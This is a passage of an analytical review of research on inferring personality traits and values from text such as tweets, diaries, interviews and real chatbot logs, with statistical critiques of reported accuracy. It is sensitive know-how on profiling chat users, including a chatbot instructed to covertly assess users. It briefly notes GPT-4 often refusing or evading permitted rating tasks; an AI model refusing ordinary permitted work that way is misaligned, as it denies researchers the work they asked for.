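Five texts give more than half of the correlation that 500 would give. Going from five to fifty texts improves the result for only about five people in 100, and beyond fifty, more text makes almost no difference. The correlation's limit of .42 comes from errors in the questionnaire and the weak connection between writing and values, neither of which more text can change.

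### Five messages about one problem

The Spearman–Brown formula holds only if the texts are interchangeable, meaning that each is drawn independently from the whole range of things the person writes. Five messages about one problem at work don't meet that condition.

If messages on different subjects still correlate at .10, and a shared problem accounts for another 30% of the variance in scores, the remaining 60% is specific to each message. Averaging shrinks only that part, so the reliability of five messages about the same problem is .10 / (.10 + .30 + .60/5), or .19, compared with .36 for five messages on unrelated subjects. Unlimited messages about the problem would raise the reliability only to .25, the same as three messages on unrelated subjects.

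If Ana spends a week complaining about a manager who checks everything she does, every message will look like evidence that she values independence. But the fifth complaint adds very little to the first, because most people would want more independence from that manager. This is hard to notice because the messages agree with one another. If any two such messages correlated at .40, the Spearman-Brown formula would give five of them a reliability of .77, which would overstate how well they measure their writer's values.

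Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, scored the language, Big Five traits and values of Twitter users, using 2,000 tweets from each person. Haber then scored smaller batches of the same person's tweets, from 20 up to 1,000, and measured how many percentiles each batch score was from the full score. Batches of consecutive tweets were notably further off than batches of the same size picked at random from the person's history. Tweets written close together resemble each other and are less typical of the person.

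The values scores, which came from the Reddit-based model by Chen and colleagues, also varied more from batch to batch than the Big Five scores, although both used the same word categories. So a sample large enough to give a stable score for someone's extraversion may still be too small for their values.

### Minimum amounts

With 200 consecutive tweets, the average difference in Haber's test fell below 10 percentiles. At that level, a person who belongs at the 50th percentile would typically appear around the 40th or the 60th. For the Big Five, the equivalent amount of text was about 4,000 to 5,000 words, roughly 100 times what Ana has written. Being 95% sure that the difference was small took far more text. These figures are slightly optimistic because each batch was part of the full sample it was compared with.

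They also concern stability, not accuracy. *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman, 2021) tested three tools on comments by software developers, 267 of whom had filled in a personality questionnaire. It excluded anyone with fewer than 100 words in total. One of the tools, IBM's Personality Insights, did not accept texts that short, so it could not have analysed Ana's 48 words. The three tools gave comparable results and performed best when developers had written 600 to 1,200 words on average.

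Even at their best, however, the tools were inaccurate. Van Mil and colleagues report an average error of 41%, apparently on a scale from 0 for the lowest score in the sample to 1 for the highest. If developers' true scores were spread evenly over that scale, guessing 0.5 for everyone would give an average error of only 25%. The tools were trained on essays, blogs and tweets, and technical discussion contains things that distort their scores. For instance, GitHub users type an exclamation mark to insert an image, and one of the tools could count it as a sign of high conscientiousness and neuroticism. A thousand words may be enough for a tool to reach its usual accuracy, but that accuracy depends on whether the tool suits the kind of text.

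A minimum word count from one medium doesn't transfer easily to another. In Haber's data, swearing was 70 times as common on Twitter as in business email and company forums, and 54 of 68 word categories differed greatly between the media. The same openness score would be high for a Twitter user and low for someone who writes wiki pages. Messages to a chatbot are another medium, full of instructions and pasted drafts, so a program should compare Ana with other people who write to chatbots.

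Studies that compare short and long texts can't easily isolate the effect of length if the texts also differ in kind. *LEX-EC* (2026) uses three sets of texts, averaging 17, 89 and 672 words, but the shortest are Facebook statuses, the middle ones are forum introductions by graduate students, and the longest are essays. If a model does better on the essays, the reason could be their length, subject or vocabulary. A cleaner test removes some of each person's text and measures how much worse the predictions become.

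### From ten tweets to two hundred

*25 Tweets to Know You* (Arnoux, Xu and colleagues at IBM, 2017) tested how well a program could predict personality from different numbers of tweets. The researchers recruited 1,323 Twitter users who had each written at least 200 tweets, not counting retweets, and had them fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The program averaged the word embeddings for each user's tweets and then used Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts a person's score largely from the scores of people with similar averages. For each user held back from training, the researchers drew 20 random sets of tweets, at sizes ranging from 10 to 200, and calculated how well the predictions for each size correlated with the questionnaire scores.

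Accuracy rose with the number of tweets. With all of a user's tweets (1,020 on average), the correlation averaged .33 across the five traits, ranging from .25 for extraversion to .42 for neuroticism. With 25 tweets, the new program did as well as the best older method did with 200.

The new program is a real improvement, but "know you" overstates what it can do. With 200 tweets, its correlation was 37% higher than the best older method's. If its correlation was about .33, the older method's was about .24, which the new program matched with 25 tweets. A correlation of .24 puts about 58 people in 100 in the correct half for a trait, compared with 61 for the new program with 200 tweets.

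Arnoux and colleagues did not test fewer than ten tweets, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate for smaller numbers. For the correlation to rise by 37% from 25 to 200 tweets, single tweets by the same author would have to correlate at only about .03, well below the .10 assumed in the example above. Five tweets would then give a correlation of about .14, or 54 people in 100. Tweets in the study had about 15 words each, so Ana's five messages contain about as many words as three of those tweets.

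The program would probably be less accurate with a person's latest 25 tweets than with the random sets, because those were drawn from the person's whole history and so avoided the clustering that Haber found. The researchers also tested the program on 55 ordinary users with an average of 28 tweets each, and its average error was 25% smaller than the older phrase-based method's. However, they reported no correlations for this group, and a program can keep its average error low by making a near-average guess for everyone.

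The amount of text needed also depends on how a program analyses it. Above about 75 tweets, or 1,125 words, the older phrase-based method beat LIWC's word categories, but below that it did worse, because a short text rarely contains the phrases the method has learned. The embeddings covered 92% of the words in the tweets, while LIWC covered 62%. A language model can interpret nearly every word and the grammar as well, so it should get more out of five messages than any of these programs, but it is still limited by the evidence in the text. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025), the correlations between the model's estimates and self-reports shrank towards zero as the researchers removed tweets, even though its stated confidence stayed relatively high.

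### Why more text can fail to help

Language models don't always do better with more text, although the formula predicts that every additional text helps at least a little. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. For the six people who had written the most, they gave GPT-4 the posts in gradually longer portions. As the text grew, some of its errors fell, some stayed flat, and some rose. In a comparison on the longest text, the small models' errors fluctuated more than GPT-4's.

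Six people are too few to show that more text doesn't help on average, since the error for one person can rise or fall by luck. The same study's comparison of answers with and without posts is more informative. When the questions came one at a time, GPT-4's average error for openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was .50 with a person's posts and .58 without them. Across all the models and traits, posts sometimes helped much more than this, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made the answers worse. If a model's answers depend mostly on its general assumptions about people, there's little reason to expect them to improve with each extra page. All four models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues note that newer ones may handle long texts better.

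Part of the explanation may be that the formula describes an average of separate scores, but a language model that reads 3,000 words in one prompt doesn't calculate an average. One dramatic post may affect its answer more than fifty dull ones. The cause can also be mechanical. Gemma, one of the small models, gave invalid answers once the text passed roughly 3,500 words.

Irrelevant text is another likely cause. *BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) improved predictions from student essays by giving the model only the passages closest in meaning to the trait being predicted. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used recorded interviews and got its highest correlations from about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than the full transcripts. A longer conversation may therefore give worse predictions than a shorter one if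 the later part doesn't show what the person is like. But if the extra text is relevant and the model uses it sensibly, it should still improve predictions.

### What the chatbot asks about

The largest differences come from the kind of conversation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) randomly assigned 566 Americans to talk to one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. They told one version to have a natural conversation while secretly working out the user's Big Five traits, and another to get to know the user as if they had just met. The third version's only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

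The researchers told half of the participants to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they normally would. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about. Each person sent 15 messages and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 was given the transcripts but no worked examples, and rated each user from 1 to 5 on the five traits. The researchers averaged three ratings and compared the result with the questionnaire.

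| Chatbot's instructions | Mean correlation, users told to converse | Mean correlation, users free to do anything | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the user's personality | .438 | .448 | .443 |
| Get to know the user | .248 | .188 | .218 |
| Be a helpful assistant | .126 | .109 | .117 |

On the median test, the three overall figures correspond to about 65, 57 and 54 people in 100. By comparison, Park and colleagues' program reached an average of .38 from thousands of words of Facebook posts, while a chatbot that asked suitable questions did better with 15 messages.

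What the researchers told the users made no significant difference, so the results depended mainly on the chatbot's behaviour. The number of messages was the same in every group, although people may have written longer ones when the chatbot asked about their lives. Even so, length alone seems unlikely to explain a correlation nearly four times as high.

The averages for the assistant version are very uncertain, because each of the six groups had only about 94 people. Of the ten correlations for the assistant (five traits in two groups), four were significantly above zero in a one-sided test, but only one had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, with a lower end of .003. The correlations were highest for agreeableness, at .209 and .183. For conscientiousness they were -.004 and .062, so GPT-4 could tell almost nothing from the transcripts about how organised people were. This is a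 little surprising, since an assistant spends much of its time helping people get things done.

A correlation also doesn't reflect errors that affect everyone equally. Across all the groups, GPT-4 rated people lower than they rated themselves on every trait, by about 1.5 points for neuroticism on the five-point scale. It could partly tell which users were more anxious than others, but it described nearly all of them as calmer than they said they were.

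Questions help so much, according to trait activation theory, because people show a trait when the situation gives them a reason to. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues used this theory to design a chatbot job interview in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*. A question about a quarrel with a colleague lets people show how agreeable they are, while a request to convert pounds to euros doesn't. The same should be true of values, because people reveal their priorities when two of their goals conflict.

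Even good questions don't guarantee full answers. In the working paper by Sylvara and colleagues, 218 people answered 15 questions from a chatbot, writing an average of 48 words per question. In an earlier study, human interviewers asked 203 people the same questions and got an average of 166 words per question, even though they had told people to be brief. The answers in a full interview therefore totaled about 720 words with the chatbot and 2,490 with a person.

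Differences in setting and in how people answered may explain more of the gap than the chatbot does. The human interviews took place in Switzerland, where people spoke their answers as practice for real job applications, while the chatbot interviews were with Americans who typed. Most people say more than they would type. The shorter answers also didn't make every judgment worse. Human raters' scores for extraversion correlated with self-reports at .45 in the spoken interviews and at only .19 and .28 in the two chatbot samples, but for agreeableness the correlation rose from .18 to .29 and .36.

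### Ordinary assistant logs

Most of what people send to chatbots resembles the assistant condition in the study by Peters and colleagues. A company that runs a model over a user's last 15 requests should therefore expect correlations closer to .12 than .44, at least with a model like GPT-4.

Longer logs should allow more accurate inferences, and the formulas give a rough estimate of how much more accurate. If the correlation levelled off at .40 with unlimited requests, about what large amounts of Facebook text gave, a log would need four or five separate sessions of 15 requests to match a single getting-to-know-you chat. Ten sessions would give a correlation of about .28. The sessions would have to cover different subjects, which a programmer's thousand requests to fix the same piece of software would not.

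Real logs may also be more revealing than those in the experiment. Peters and colleagues point out that their participants used the assistant because a study required it, and that people with a genuine need might disclose more about their circumstances. Ana's messages fit this suggestion, since few people would make up a request for an excuse to miss family dinner. A log that covers many months also avoids some of the clustering found in consecutive tweets. However, all of these correlations are for traits, and Haber's results suggest that scores for values need more text to become stable.

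Asking someone like Ana a single question might reveal more about her values than another month of her requests. If the chatbot asked why she wanted to skip dinner, she might answer that she was working nights until March, or that her parents still tried to run her life. The first answer would greatly weaken the case that she puts independence before family, and the second would strengthen it. Fifty more questions from her about cheap tickets would probably not affect it either way.

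## How well language models read personality from text

Peters and colleagues told their chatbot to work out its users' personalities, and it could choose its own questions. Models usually have to work with existing text instead. Researchers have tested them on Facebook posts, diaries, interviews, LinkedIn profiles and ChatGPT logs. Most tried to predict the Big Five traits, because there are well-tested questionnaires for these traits and large collections of text from people who have filled them in.

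Results on personality are a useful guide to how well models infer values, because the two tasks have the same steps and many of the same pitfalls. But a trait score is a poor substitute for a value score. Suppose a model's estimates of a trait correlate at .30 with self-reports, and the trait correlates at .15 with some value, the average in the research Altmann cites. If the model has no other information relevant to the value, its estimates will correlate with the value at .30 × .15, or .045, which puts 51 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. Even for agreeableness and power, one of the most closely related pairs, the correlation would be only .30 × .57, or .17, which puts 55 in 100 on the correct side.

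### From prompt to score

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) is an early test on 1,000 adults who had used a Facebook personality app between 2007 and 2012. Each had answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. The latest 200 came to about 3,400 words per person.

The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each trait and return only the numbers. The test was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. The models of the time couldn't take in all the posts at once, so the researchers supplied 20 posts at a time and averaged the ten sets of ratings. They ran the whole process three times, averaged again, and correlated the results with the questionnaire.

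GPT-4's correlations were .33 for openness, .32 for extraversion and agreeableness, .29 for neuroticism and .26 for conscientiousness. Its average was .31 and GPT-3.5's was .27, which correspond to placing about 60 and 59 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. Park and colleagues' program had reached .38 on similar posts, but they had trained it using tens of thousands of completed questionnaires. GPT-4 came fairly close with a prompt a few sentences long. Most of its correlations were near their maximum well before the 200th post.

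Some later researchers describe each trait in the prompt with adjectives such as "talkative" and "reserved", while others tell the model to answer a questionnaire as if it were the person who wrote the text. Many now repeat each request several times, or send it to several models, and average the answers.

### When models agree with each other

Averaging ratings has limited benefit because models make many of the same mistakes. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italians and ran each request ten times. Gemini gave nearly the same ratings every time, with single-run reliabilities of about .90 to .98, while GPT-4o's reliabilities ranged from .64 to .89. After averaging over runs and years, the two models' ratings correlated with each other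 at .58 to .83, depending on the trait.

The models' combined ratings correlated with self-reports at only .13 to .23. The questionnaire had just two items per trait, and correcting for its unreliability raises the range to .18 to .31. Marengo and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex, so the correlations exclude any accuracy that came from, say, recognising a young woman and rating her like other young women.

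Two models can therefore agree about someone and both be wrong. If both treat posts about parties as a sign of extraversion, they will both misjudge the shy man who shares such posts to please his friends. A formula shows how much this limits averaging. Suppose the scores from each of m models correlate with self-reports at v, and the scores from any two models correlate with each other at c. Then

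correlation of the averaged scores with self-reports = v × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c))

With v = .30 and c = .70, averaging seven models gives .35, and averaging an unlimited number gives .36. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share. For the same reason, asking one model the same question again does little to check its answer.

### Diaries and streams of thought

The most encouraging results come from people talking freely about their lives. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven commercial models to score transcripts for the Big Five traits. The transcripts came from recordings of people saying whatever was on their minds and from short daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks, including ratings by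 people who know the person and scores from specially trained programs. The average across all the models matched best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which matters because scores could match people's self-image without being related to how they live.

The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind*, goes further than the study. It opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends do, but acknowledges further down that the researchers did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The comparison relies on figures from other studies, which used different people and texts. The sample was also small, at a little over 160 people across both kinds of recording.

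In a second study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) looked at psychological problems in the same group of diarists. The 108 adults took about a minute to describe the most significant event of their day, including how they had behaved and felt. Each person recorded about 15 entries averaging 120 words, which gave the models about 1,800 words per person. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other models rated every entry from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problem, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. Participants also filled in an 81-item questionnaire about their symptoms at the end of each day.

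The correlation between the models' ratings and the daily self-reports averaged .42 across the five personality problems, which would place about 64 people in 100 in the correct half of the group. It was highest for negative affectivity (a tendency towards distress), at .61, and at least .32 for detachment, disinhibition, antagonism and anankastia (a kind of rigid perfectionism). The ratings also distinguished a person's worse days from their better ones to some extent, with an average correlation of .28.

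Ringwald and colleagues point out that .42 is almost the same as the agreement between people and their friends, relatives or clinicians in earlier research on psychological problems. This comparison may be too favourable to the models, because the diaries and the daily questionnaires covered the same fortnight. Someone who had a terrible two weeks would score high on both even if they weren't unusually distressed in general. The average correlation with a questionnaire that participants filled in before the diaries began was only .28. The statistical method behind the .42 also estimates each person's underlying average, which removes some of the noise from having only 15 days of data, so a plain correlation between the two sets of averages would probably be lower.

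With 108 people, a correlation of .42 also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .25 to .56. But the models' ratings of negative affectivity correlated at .54 with ratings from clinical interviews, so at least that result doesn't depend on questionnaires.

### Interviews and LinkedIn profiles

Zhu and colleagues got much worse results from longer texts. They used recorded interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, 518 of whom had complete scores on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4.1 mini and two open models rated each transcript. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness, and no model got above .15 on any of the other four. When the models predicted answers to individual questions instead, the best correlation was .27, for "tends to be lazy".

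The same study shows how the choice of metric can flatter a model. The researchers sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high. In most tests, over 70% of the models' answers were correct or only one category off. That sounds good, but a model that answered "moderate" for everybody would never be more than one category off. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

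The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was never above .09 for any of the five traits, so chance would have produced nearly as many exact matches. The answers were very repeatable, however. Over three runs, the reliability of one model's trait scores was between .81 and 1.00.

The researchers also varied the amount of text. When GPT-4o mini got only 100 tokens of each interview, most of its correlations were below .06, and the one for extraversion was negative. With 1,000 tokens, the length that worked best, the correlations rose to .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness. For three of the traits, errors were largest with the full transcripts. Ana's five messages come to fewer than 100 tokens, so on this evidence a small model could infer almost nothing about her personality from them.

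A newer model did no better. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, gave the same 518 interviews to GPT-5 mini with a slightly revised prompt. Its best correlation was .16, again for conscientiousness, and the other four were between -.09 and .07. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference.

People write LinkedIn profiles for employers, so the profiles might be expected to reveal less. Härtel had Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, rate 406 of them and compared the ratings with the owners' test scores. The correlations were .24 for intelligence and .20 for both openness and extraversion, or 56 to 58 people in 100. For the less visible traits, there was no convincing relationship. Copilot rated every profile twice, and for some of those traits the two sets of ratings correlated at only .31,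 making them much less stable than the ratings in the Facebook and interview studies. It also tended to rate people favourably and within a narrow range. Härtel concludes that claims about reading personality from LinkedIn are potentially harmful because they may lead employers to treat applicants unfairly.

### Real ChatGPT logs

None of these texts is much like Ana's. The closest are in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, a study from ETH Zurich by Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026). The researchers collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 users, sorted them by topic, and gave the users a personality test. They then trained RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which of three classes a user belonged to on each trait. A company could build such a classifier only if many of its users had taken a personality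 test, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot to describe someone.

Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Euronews) that the classifiers were right up to 61% of the time and did better with longer chat histories. The 61% figure means little without the base rate. Guessing at random among three classes would be right a third of the time, but if 55% of users were in the middle class, always answering "middle" would be right 55% of the time.

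Some datasets do have such lopsided classes. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four small models on several collections, including one of 14,221 Reddit posts, about 82% of which carried a label meaning "not conscientious". On a collection of student essays with almost equal classes, the best older programs usually scored 55% to 65%, and none of the five language models beat the strongest older program.

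The classes in the ChatGPT study may also have been unequal. If each class held exactly a third of the users and the scores followed a normal distribution, an accuracy of 61% would require a correlation with the test of roughly .7 or more. That is well above the median of .51 that Dobewall and colleagues found for people who know each other well, and far above the other results for incidental text. A large middle class would be a less surprising explanation.

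Cögendez and colleagues also report improvements over a baseline, which are easier to interpret. Their leading example is extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, the classifier was right about 48% of the time. They describe the classifiers as better than random "in multiple cases", so presumably others were no better than random. With five traits and many topics, the best result is probably partly due to luck.

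News reports partly disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Both Desmarais and RBC-Ukraine name emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), but Desmarais adds agreeableness and RBC-Ukraine adds extraversion. One possible explanation is that agreeableness had the higher raw accuracy and extraversion the larger gain over its baseline. Desmarais names conscientiousness as the hardest to infer, which matches the experiment by Peters and colleagues, in which GPT-4 could infer almost nothing about that trait from requests to an ordinary assistant.

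It makes sense that conversations about relationships would be the most revealing. A reader can learn more about how outgoing someone is from a request for advice about a flatmate who never wants company than from a request to convert a recipe. Three of Ana's five messages concern her family or her manager, so her messages may be more informative than a typical five.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Text per person | Self-report | Correlations |
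|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 200 Facebook posts, about 3,400 words | 100 items | .26 to .33 |
| Marengo and colleagues, two models averaged | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook activity | 10 items | .13 to .23 |
| Ringwald and colleagues, six models averaged | 108 | About 15 diaries, 1,800 words | 81 items every day | .32 to .61 (psychological problems) |
| Zhu and colleagues, best of three models | 518 | One interview, about 3,000 words | 10 items | Up to .25 |
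| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 518 | The same interviews | 10 items | -.09 to .16 |
| Härtel, Copilot | 406 | One LinkedIn profile | Test scores | .20 for openness and extraversion |

Part of the explanation is that the diarists were answering a question about how they had behaved and felt, while LinkedIn users are usually presenting themselves to employers. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait led to more accurate scores than generic prompts did, because the answers contained more information about the trait.

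This can't explain the poor results from the interviews, though. The interviewers asked about things like coping and good or bad experiences, which should be at least as revealing as a diary, and the transcripts were longer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unconstrained narratives may be easier to score than semi-structured interviews, but the diarists also had specific instructions. A more likely reason is that the diaries covered about 15 different days, while each interview took place in one sitting, often with questions about a hardship that many participants shared. If every firefighter in a study describes a bad fire, much of what they say will reflect the fire rather than their personalities.

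Unreliable questionnaire scores also lower every correlation, but not by enough to explain the results. The interview study used only two items per trait, and the reliability of its self-reports ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. Correcting for this raises GPT-5 mini's highest correlation from .16 to only .19, and correlations near zero stay near zero.

The self-reports in that study are also unusually low on two traits. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants averaged 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness, although people usually place themselves above the midpoint on both. In the two Facebook studies, the models rated people lower on these traits than people rated themselves, but in the interview study the models rated them higher. The participants may have been unusual, since many were dealing with injury, illness or stress. But the researchers pooled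 five studies, and a difference in how one of them gave or scored the questionnaire could produce the same pattern. In that case, even a model that judged the interviews correctly would seem inaccurate.

The last obvious difference is in the models used. Ringwald and colleagues averaged the results of six large models, of which GPT-5 did best, while the interview studies mostly used smaller, cheaper models and scored each one separately. Averaging alone would not raise .16 to .42. Without a test of the large models on the interviews, or of the small ones on the diaries, it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to size.

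### What a stronger model could improve

The newest models named in these studies came out in 2025. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a November 2026 study in which people and chatbots judged the same self-descriptions, but the newest model it lists is Gemini 2.5. The models available at the end of 2026 may do better, but only up to a limit.

Imagine an ideal reader who extracts everything a text reveals about a trait and makes the best possible estimate from it. Let R be the correlation between the ideal reader's estimates and people's self-reports, and let g be the correlation between a model's estimates and the ideal ones. Then

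correlation between the model's estimates and self-reports = R × g

This holds because the model's only input is the text, so it can match the self-reports only by using information in the text. A stronger model can raise g towards 1 but can't change R, which depends on the text and the questionnaire.

There is some evidence that g has been well below 1. On Facebook posts, R must be at least about .38, because Park and colleagues' program reached that. If the posts in the two studies were equally informative, GPT-4's .31 means that its g was no higher than about .8. Di Cursi and colleagues also describe a study of 155 Czechs who each wrote a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. Two outside raters judged the writers' personalities better than GPT-4 did. If the raters saw only the letters, GPT-4 missed some of the information in them.

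Some of these losses look fixable. In the tests by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4 often refused to rate people or gave evasive answers, and smaller models sometimes returned text that wasn't a rating at all. Copilot's unstable ratings are another problem that a better model, or just more runs, could reduce. A stronger model might also make better use of context. When Ringwald and colleagues asked GPT-5 to justify its ratings, it treated one person's habit of drinking alone when sad as a way of coping by avoidance rather than as impulsiveness. A word counter would have registered only the drinking. (Explanations that a model gives afterwards may not describe how it reached the rating.)

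So far, training on examples has helped more than switching to a newer model. Chawota and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) was the most accurate method they tried and zero-shot scoring the least. In the 2026 interview study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants gave correlations of up to .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness among the remaining 20%. If these figures are right, R for conscientiousness in those interviews is at least .72, and the prompted models missed most of what could be inferred from the transcripts.

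That conclusion may be too optimistic, because the model could have learned to recognise groups rather than people. The participants included firefighters, students, people with multiple sclerosis and people recovering from injuries, and each group answered different questions. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model can do well by detecting who talks about fires. This would fit the results of a simpler program, whose predictions of conscientiousness had a correlation of .58 when it learned from 82 of the interviews but .48 when it learned from 414. More examples should help a program to learn subtle signs of character, while a few dozen may be enough to tell the groups apart. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the correlation fell because they hadn't tuned the program's settings. Testing the models within each group would help to show which explanation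 is right.

Other errors would remain even with a better model, because the texts leave things out. When Chawota and colleagues trained programs to predict direct evaluations of people's narratives, rather than the writers' self-reports, the correlations averaged .83. Programs can evidently learn to judge what is on the page quite well, so much of their remaining disagreement with self-reports probably comes from what people leave out. Ringwald and colleagues found that self-rated antagonism was more closely linked to narcissism and impulsiveness than the models' ratings of it were. They suggest that people admit to such behaviour when a questionnaire asks about it but don't mention it when describing their day. Five messages leave out far more. If Ana and a woman with quite different priorities sent the same five, any model would describe them both the same way and be wrong about at least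 one of them.

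## How well language models infer values from chats and sample opinions

Researchers have tested models on values less often than on personality, but with a wider range of evidence, from ordinary conversation alone to two hundred of a person's survey answers or a long interview about their life. More explicit evidence helps, but less than one might expect, and some of the best-known accuracy figures depend a lot on what models know about people in general.

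### A month of chat

The study by Yun and colleagues comes closest to Ana's situation. Twenty people texted Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was told to act like a curious friend. Over an average of 24 days, each person sent about 159 messages on subjects such as work, friends and hobbies. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used each person's chat history to answer all 57 PVQ-RR questions as if it were that person. The participants had also filled in the questionnaire themselves.

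The chats were less casual than they looked, because before each session Gemini used the person's earlier messages to write Day a conversation plan. Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, but one version of the planning task included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The nearest equivalent in the experiment by Peters and colleagues is therefore the chatbot that tried to get to know people, which inferred their traits better than the ordinary assistant did.

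Gemini's answers matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. At the level of the 19 values, Yun and colleagues report a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rank orders) of about .58, which they call moderate.

None of these figures comes with a baseline. If participants' answers were spread evenly over the scale, random guesses would come within one point 44% of the time. A program that answered 5 to every question would be within one point whenever someone chose 4, 5 or 6. Since most people rate most values as fairly important, that program might well match Gemini's 63.6% without reading any messages.

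The .58 has the same problem. Yun and colleagues don't explain how they pooled it, but any obvious method gives a model credit for knowing that people generally care more about their friends than about power. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues removed the part of the profile common to most people, their match between text and questionnaire fell by about 50% for essays and 70% for Facebook. If the .58 fell as much, about .2 to .3 would remain. This is a rough guess, since a language model may rely on the typical profile more or less than a word counter does.

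The results for individual values are a better guide. For these, Yun and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the model's errors with the errors it would make if someone shuffled its answers:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error after shuffling)

A model that gave the same answer every time would score 0, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing. Some of the results were:

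| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | .48 |
| Achievement | 79% | .41 |
| Stimulation | 62% | .37 |
| Benevolence as caring | 76% | .33 |
| Tradition | 54% | .15 |
| Societal security | 54% | .08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 75% | .01 |

The model came within one point on 75% of the answers about self-direction of thought, but its kappa was practically zero. Most people say they like to form their own opinions, so it is easy to guess nearly right but hard to tell who holds this value most strongly. For humility, the model was more than one point off 41% of the time but had its highest kappa, because it could partly distinguish humbler participants from the others.

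Gemini's kappa averaged about .25 across all 19 values. The friends, couples and relatives in Skimina and Cieciuch's study agreed at .35, but that was a correlation between whole value scores, which tends to be higher than a kappa for single answers. So Gemini may have judged these people nearly as well as a friend would.

It may also have done much worse, because the sample was only 20 people. A correlation of .25 among 20 people has a 95% confidence interval from about -.2 to .6, and the order of the values in the table may be largely due to chance. (The reported percentages also fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people, not 20.) The participants were all in their twenties, and Yun and colleagues had recruited them through personal and professional networks. In a group this similar, a description of the typical member fits almost everyone, and differences between members are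 harder to detect. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge older people or people from other backgrounds.

Yun and colleagues also found that Gemini's three answers for each value were about as consistent as people's own answers (median alpha of .78 for Gemini and .72 for people). They suggest that, for roughly half of the values, conversations can yield assessments as internally consistent as those from surveys. But a model's answers to three similar questions will also be consistent if it bases them all on the same wrong impression of the person.

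### When a subject never comes up

Gemini tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect it picked up a general lean towards openness to change from its training data. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested leaned the same way. These errors also make people look more typical than they are, because people almost everywhere rank self-direction high and tradition and power low.

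Other errors involved topics that people hadn't mentioned explicitly. One man had rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6 but had never discussed it with Day. Gemini answered 2 on his behalf, with the explanation that it was "not really something I think about". Another man rated caring for nature 6, and Gemini answered 2 for him. He had talked to Day about meditation, which he thought was obviously connected with nature.

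The model could also read too much into a trivial remark. It gave one participant a 2 on the value of being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, but he answered 5. Indirect evidence was sometimes enough, though. One man had never mentioned national security, but Gemini matched his answer of 5 on it by combining his strategy games, his reading about AI risks and his plans for law school.

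Gemini had to choose a number from 1 to 6 for every question, which encourages errors on topics the person's texts don't cover. In *Value Faces* (2026), 12 models rated the values that people showed in 245 conversations, with instructions to answer "no data" if a value never came up. When the models did give ratings, which ran from 1 to 5, any two models differed by 0.84 points on average. That figure measures agreement between models and doesn't directly measure accuracy.

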